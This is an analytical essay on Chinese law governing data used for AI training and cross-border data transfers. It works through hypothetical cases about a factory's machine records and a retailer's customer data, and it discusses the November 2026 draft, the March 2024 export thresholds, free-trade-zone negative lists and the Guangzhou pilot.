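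Point 12 requires everyone who relies on the draft to strictly observe the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It also warns against data poisoning, unlawful exports and other abuses.

### A worked hypothetical: the factory's records

Suppose the invented factory sells 18 months of machine records to an AI company for 2 million yuan. The contract covers price and delivery but does not mention AI. The factory has a registration certificate and has deleted the operators' names. The buyer trains a model that predicts breakdowns well. Then an engineer notices that a column of login codes matches a staff list, so the records identify all 120 operators, none of whom consented to the sale.

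The draft largely settles any dispute between the two companies about AI. The factory can't object that it sold the records only for maintenance statistics, because the draft allows training when the contract doesn't mention it. But this permission applies only if the buyer breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights, so it covers the temperatures and vibrations but does not make it lawful to use the login codes.

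The factory broke the Personal Information Protection Law when it sold the login records to an AI company. It may have recorded the logins lawfully, since Article 13 lets employers handle information without consent where they need it to manage staff under lawful labour rules. But the sale was not staff management, so the factory should have told the operators and obtained their separate consent. If the records trace each operator's movements, the rules on sensitive information may also apply.

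The buyer also lacked a lawful ground, even though it did not know it was handling personal information. Its ignorance matters mainly to compensation. Under Article 69, a company whose handling causes harm is presumed to be at fault unless it can prove otherwise, so the buyer would benefit from evidence that it took care. The certificate would help, but it shows who holds the commercial rights, not whether the operators consented. A judge might reasonably ask why nobody at the company looked at the columns before training. Once the buyer knows, Article 47 requires it to delete the unlawful records, or to stop all use of them if deletion is technically too difficult.

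The hardest question is whether the buyer may run the model. The draft would let the buyer keep its rights in the model, but permission to run it depends on what the model has learned. If the operators' login codes made no difference to its predictions, the model probably contains nothing about them. If the codes helped because some operators pushed their machines harder than others, the model may have learned those operators' habits, and using it could count as handling their information again. The buyer's safest course would be to remove the login code column and retrain the model.

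The incentives are also a problem. Say the model is worth 10 million yuan, a court awards each operator 2,000 yuan, and the authorities fine the buyer 1 million. The buyer would pay 1.24 million in total and still be 8.76 million ahead, before counting what it spent on the data and training. Article 66 also allows the authorities to confiscate unlawful gains, but the draft doesn't settle whether those include the model's earnings. The draft also doesn't limit the protection to buyers who acted in good faith. It should, because otherwise a careless buyer could treat compensation as a cheap licence fee.

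### Lenient inputs or individual control

Lin would go further than the draft and change how regulators treat personal information itself. He argues for "lenient entry, strict exit" (宽进严出), meaning that regulators should relax the rules on what goes into a model and concentrate on what comes out and how people use it. Developers training general-purpose AI could leave some personal information in the data, or remove only direct identifiers such as identity numbers, fingerprints and faces. In return, they would have to manage the data securely and ensure that the model's output, including the behaviour of any machine it controls, was safe. Lin also wants a national list of restricted data, simpler guidance for small companies and insurance against data breaches.

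The case for Lin's proposal is strong when people appear in the data by accident. Training a model on machine vibrations doesn't require knowing who operated the machines, and deleting the login codes would protect 120 operators more than asking for their consent. Lin also cites research that found European companies cut their data use by nearly a quarter compared with North American ones after Europe's privacy law took effect. This is good evidence that strict rules have a downside, but it does not measure what people gained in privacy. Removing faces would damage video in the way Lin complains about, so his proposal helps car and robot makers only if they may keep faces in.

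Strict control of outputs also comes too late to prevent some harms, because a training set can leak before the model produces anything. Filters are imperfect as well. The summary of You Yunting's article describes a ban on generating celebrities' faces as a superficial barrier, because a model trained on public photographs can easily match other faces to names.

Wang Wanqing (2026), in *机器学习中已公开个人数据的合法利用路径*, argues for more individual control. She thinks public personal data should generally be open to AI training, but argues that lenient collection leaves people unable to decide what happens to their information. She wants developers to assess whether collecting the data is legitimate, apply safeguards that match the type of information, and disclose their training data after launch so that people can intervene.

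Disclosure is the most persuasive part of her proposal because the law already lets people refuse the use of their public information, but that right is of little use to people who don't know their posts are in a training set. However, a detailed list of training data could reveal trade secrets or even the personal information it is meant to protect, and removing one person's influence from a finished model is expensive. Developers could avoid much of this by offering a search tool that lets people check for their own information, and by applying refusals the next time they train a model.

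The Supreme People's Court takes an approach close to Lin's for public information. It generally permits training on such information, but its opinion supports people who sue when someone trains on their voice without consent and produces a recognisable imitation. According to the court's newspaper, one member of the committee that reviewed the opinion wanted it to make AI companies and judges more careful with personal information.

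The November draft gives Lin clearer rules for buyers but not his exemption for personal information, which would probably require the legislature to act. It gives Wang Wanqing less. Point 10 encourages companies to record where their data came from, who authorised its use and how they processed it, but mainly to help companies and mediators resolve disputes. The draft does not require anyone to show these records to the people the data is about, though companies that keep them would already have much of what they need to answer a worker or patient who asks.

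## Sending data across China's borders

The permissions in the NDA's November 2026 draft do not cover sending data abroad. The draft mentions data exports only once, where it lists unlawful cross-border transfers among the abuses to prevent. The CAC administers the export rules, and Liu's agency cannot waive them.

### Liu on openness

Liu has discussed cross-border data transfers mainly in terms of openness and cooperation. In March 2024, the month the CAC relaxed its data export rules, he praised changes that made sending data abroad easier. A year later, according to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he promised "high-level opening" (高水平开放) in the data field, more cooperation with important countries and regions, good conditions for Chinese and foreign digital companies, and high-quality services for companies operating in China. Foreign companies could reasonably expect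 a warmer reception, but Liu did not say they could transfer their data from China to their home countries.

His later remarks are similar. In December 2025 he told a national conference that international cooperation on data had achieved positive results that year, as Gao Kang (2025) reported in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. In July 2026 he opened a meeting in Chengdu of APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, and said there that "no single model is applicable to all economies," according to APEC's *AI's Future Depends on the Accessibility of Data* (2026). This could mean that countries with different rules should find ways to connect their systems, which other speakers also wanted, but it could equally serve to defend China's controls against foreign critics.

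The chair's statement from the meeting, which the NDA published as *APEC数据促进增长高级别圆桌会主席声明* (2026), says that members will "work to facilitate cross-border data flows". It adds that APEC's commitments are voluntary and non-binding, and a footnote says that members expressed varying views.

In *Advancing the Digital China Initiative via High-Level Data Infrastructure* (2026), an essay in the Party's theory journal, Liu also called data infrastructure a strategic move to "secure new advantages in international competition". A government that regards data as a national advantage has a reason to be careful about which data leave the country, even if it also wants to cooperate with others.

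### Three legal routes

The Personal Information Protection Law sets out three main routes for sending personal information abroad. The most demanding is a security assessment. The company first does its own assessment of the transfer, then applies through the provincial cyberspace office to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which examines what the data are, why the recipient needs them, and how the law of the recipient's country would affect their safety. Approval lasts three years.

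The second route is a standard contract written by the CAC, which the exporter and the foreign recipient both sign. They may add terms that do not conflict with it. They file the contract with the provincial office, along with an assessment of how the transfer would affect people's privacy. The third route is certification, in which an approved body checks how the exporter handles personal information and issues a certificate. The CAC and the market regulator completed the rules for certification in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

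Important data may leave China only after a security assessment. Under Article 46 of the Data Security Law, a company that sends such data abroad unlawfully faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million in serious cases.

Wang Rongming explained in an interview with Wenhui Daily (2024) that the CAC's guide counts both sending data abroad and letting people abroad access it remotely as exports. If an engineer in Paris searches a customer database in Shanghai, the company is exporting data even though the database stays in Shanghai.

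### What changed in March 2024

The CAC's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* kept the three routes but reduced the number of companies that need them. Where the older measures conflict with the Provisions, the Provisions prevail, as the consultancy Asia Growth Partners notes. These are the thresholds as the CAC issued them in March 2024, for companies that do not run critical infrastructure such as power grids:

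| Data sent abroad | Before March 2024 | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal information, under 100,000 people | Standard contract or certification | None of the three routes |
| Ordinary personal information, 100,000 to under 1 million people | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal information, 1 million people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
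| Sensitive personal information, under 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal information, 10,000 people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Important data | Security assessment | Security assessment |

The rules were relaxed only in the first two rows, but by more than the table shows. The count now starts on 1 January of the current year instead of the previous year. Under the old rules, a company that held information on 1 million people also needed an assessment to send any of it abroad.

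The Provisions also exempt some transfers whatever their size. A company may send abroad the data it needs to carry out a contract with a customer, such as a hotel booking or parcel delivery, or to manage its staff under lawful labour rules. Trade and manufacturing data that include no personal information or important data are also exempt.

The most useful change for important data is that a company need not apply for an assessment on that ground unless a regulator has told it that its data are important, or has published a notice or catalogue saying so. This partly solves the problem of vague catalogues.

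### A retailer's customer records

Suppose a foreign clothing company has 1.2 million customers in China and wants to send their names, phone numbers and purchase histories to its head office, where engineers will train a model to predict demand. The records contain nothing sensitive, no regulator has classed them as important, and the company has sent nothing else abroad this year.

The company needs a security assessment because it would send data on 1.2 million people abroad. The exemption for data needed to fulfil a contract would not apply, since the company can deliver a coat without training a model. The CAC's rules on standard contracts also forbid it from splitting the customers between two subsidiaries to stay under the limit.

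But the company also needs its customers' separate consent. If 60% agree, it can send the records of 720,000 people under a standard contract or certification. Before March 2024, it would still have needed an assessment. If it decided that a sample of 80,000 customers was enough to train the model, it would need none of the three routes, but it would still have to obtain consent and assess the effect on privacy.

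Small changes in the data can reverse this. Suppose 12,000 of the 80,000 customers belong to a children's club, and their records include the name and age of a child under 14. That information is sensitive, and 12,000 is over the limit of 10,000, so the company would again need a security assessment. It would be sensible to delete the children's details, since a model of demand for coats probably doesn't need them.

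The company could also leave the records in China, train the model there and send only the model abroad. This works best if the foreign engineers never see the records, since letting them see the records would be an export. It is less clear how the rules would treat the model. If someone could extract customers' details from it, sending it abroad might count as sending those details.

### Free-trade-zone lists

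The Provisions let each free-trade zone write a "negative list" of the data that still need one of the three routes. Companies in the zone may send other data abroad without them. Beijing published its first list in August 2024. It covers 23 business situations and 198 data fields in five sectors (cars, medicine, retail, civil aviation and AI), according to *千山叠璋，百川赴海*, a law firm's guide to the list by Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2024). The list includes both retail and AI training data, so the clothing company would have to compare its records with it field by field.

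To use the list, the company must be registered in the zone and export its data from there. The same retailer outside the zone would have to follow the national thresholds. Hainan has its own list, which covers fields including deep-sea work, seeds, commercial spaceflight, duty-free shopping and tourism. Legal Daily (2026) reported that experts at an October 2026 meeting in Haikou praised Hainan's list but said that matching it to demanding international trade rules needed further study.

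Lists of this kind make the law easier to apply, because a compliance officer can check a column name against a list more easily than against a term like "national security". They also show what the authorities fear. Beijing's 2025 list treats footage of a car's surroundings as important data if it includes faces or number plates, along with images and location data from which someone could work out the position of military sites. It also includes traffic flows and the operation of charging networks over a certain share of an area. Footage from a million cars could give a foreign army a detailed and constantly updated map, even though a single driver's clip of a junction would be of little use to it.

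The NDA has a small part in this system. Under the Provisions, the provincial cyberspace commission approves a zone's list, and the zone then files it with the CAC and the NDA, so Liu's agency sees each list but cannot veto it. Beijing's rules assign work on the list jointly to the city's cyberspace office, commerce bureau and data bureau, so the side that promotes data circulation helps draft it there.

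### The Guangzhou pilot

The NDA has more influence over experiments. In 2026 it chose ten places for its first pilots in international data cooperation. Shanghai's pilot started in May and Guangzhou's on 1 September. Zhou Yifei (2026) reports in *国家数据局：首批数据领域国际合作试点在10个地方开展* that Yu Ying, a deputy head of the agency, said it had drawn up 20 trial tasks in six areas and matched them to each place. Guangzhou is to make it easier to move medical research data across the border, while Changsha works on medicine and farming with Africa, and Nanning on digital technology with Southeast Asia.

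At the launch in Guangzhou's Nansha district, the city announced a "factory" for processing data from abroad (来数加工厂), Huang Huishi (2026) reported in *广州启动国家数据领域国际合作试点*. The name plays on the older Chinese business of assembling imported parts for export. In a 2025 trial, a company listed in Hong Kong removed identifying details from business data and sent it to Nansha, where staff cleaned the data, trained a model and sent the model back. Huang reports a 10% cost saving and a 32% efficiency gain but doesn't say how they were measured.

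This is a promising way to sell Chinese computing power and AI services, but it largely avoids the difficult question of whether the data that Chinese regulators worry about can leave the country. The factory brings in foreign data, and the March 2024 Provisions already exempt personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, provided that the company adds no Chinese personal information or important data.

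Guangzhou Laboratory leads the pilot's medical platform, with partners that include Guangzhou Medical University and Macau University of Science and Technology. The platform connects research institutions in Portugal, Brazil and Macao. Participating hospitals use federated learning, which Liu recommended in 2024, and encrypt the model parameters they exchange. The first project checks the quality of lung-function data, and the organisers hope to help at least ten hospitals study asthma and other lung diseases.

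The finished model may still reveal something about the patients, as it may when the data stays in China. Shen Zhao (2026), in *广东三地入选国家数据领域国际合作首批试点*, says that Guangzhou will also explore a data "sandbox", where companies try new methods under a regulator's supervision. A sandbox would be a good place to test how much patient information an attacker could recover from such a model.

### Why the border is harder

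In Liu's argument about the domestic market, the data holder is afraid to share but might agree if the risk fell. When data would leave China, the holder is often willing to share it, as the clothing company is, but the Chinese state hesitates. A safeguard that satisfies both companies may not satisfy the state, because a contract between them does not bind the recipient's government. A foreign court or intelligence service could demand the records, and the CAC would have no power to inspect the recipient or order it to delete them.

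Rivalry between China and the United States makes this worse. Both of China's data laws allow it to retaliate against countries that discriminate against it over data. Since April 2025, the United States has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China. A year later, a commission of the US Congress held a hearing on China's "strategy for data dominance", at which Cory gave *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). When the NDA described its ten pilots in August 2026, *China advances data pilots in bid to shape global digital cooperation* (Li, 2026) discussed them alongside a US government report that warned of China's potential advantage in shaping global data standards. Each side may therefore see the other's offers of cooperation as bids for influence.

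In *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径*, Song Yanmin (2026) sees three risks when data for generative AI cross borders: leaks and misuse of personal information, harm to the AI industry, and threats to national security and digital sovereignty. She wants China to strengthen its own supervision of these transfers and to agree with other countries to recognise one another's security standards. Recognition would save companies from having to prove their security twice. But it helps most with technical risks such as weak encryption, and seems unlikely to reassure a government that distrusts the other one.

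The case for keeping the controls is strongest for data like the car footage, where the harm could be serious, and weaker for records of coat purchases. The thresholds are based on the number of people in the data because that is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of the danger. A foreign power would learn almost nothing from the purchases of 1.2 million shoppers, yet the company would have to go through a national security assessment to send them abroad.

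The rules may also force a multinational that cannot combine its records to run and pay for two models, one for China and one for everywhere else, each trained on less data. Local exceptions help the companies that qualify, but a company with branches in several cities has more rules to follow because there are ten pilots and a growing number of zone lists.

### Did the relaxation help?

The rule changes must have reduced paperwork for many companies, since a business that sends the ordinary details of 50,000 customers abroad no longer has to file anything with the CAC. Wang Rongming said in the Wenhui Daily interview that simpler procedures had lowered compliance costs and sped up exports, but he gave no figures.

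In a set of policy answers published in April 2025, the CAC gave some results for the hardest cases, which are applications to export important data. By March it had assessed 44 applications and rejected seven, or 16%. The 44 applications covered 509 kinds of data, and the CAC allowed 325 of them to leave. Important data can therefore leave China, but approval isn't automatic. However, 44 is a very small number for an economy of China's size. Few companies may need to export such data, or many may never apply because they expect a refusal or find the paperwork too daunting. The rejection rate can't show which explanation is right.

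Local governments evidently think a burden remains. In June 2026, more than two years after the relaxation, Quanzhou set out to reduce the high compliance costs and technical barriers that smaller companies face when they move data across the border, according to You Fangming's *国家数据领域国际合作厦门、泉州试点启动* (2026). Nansha had opened Guangzhou's first service window for data exports in February, China Daily reported. *破解数据跨境流动治理堵点* (2026), a commentary on the financial site 中金在线, discusses the central leadership's call for an "efficient, convenient and secure" mechanism for cross-border data, which appears in its opinions on developing new productive forces.

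The thresholds may well help small companies less than they appear to. A Quanzhou shoemaker that sends orders from 5,000 foreign buyers to a factory abroad probably needs no approval, but someone has to read the rules to find that out, and a firm with 30 employees is unlikely to have a lawyer who can. A service window where the firm could get an answer in an afternoon could help it more than a higher threshold.
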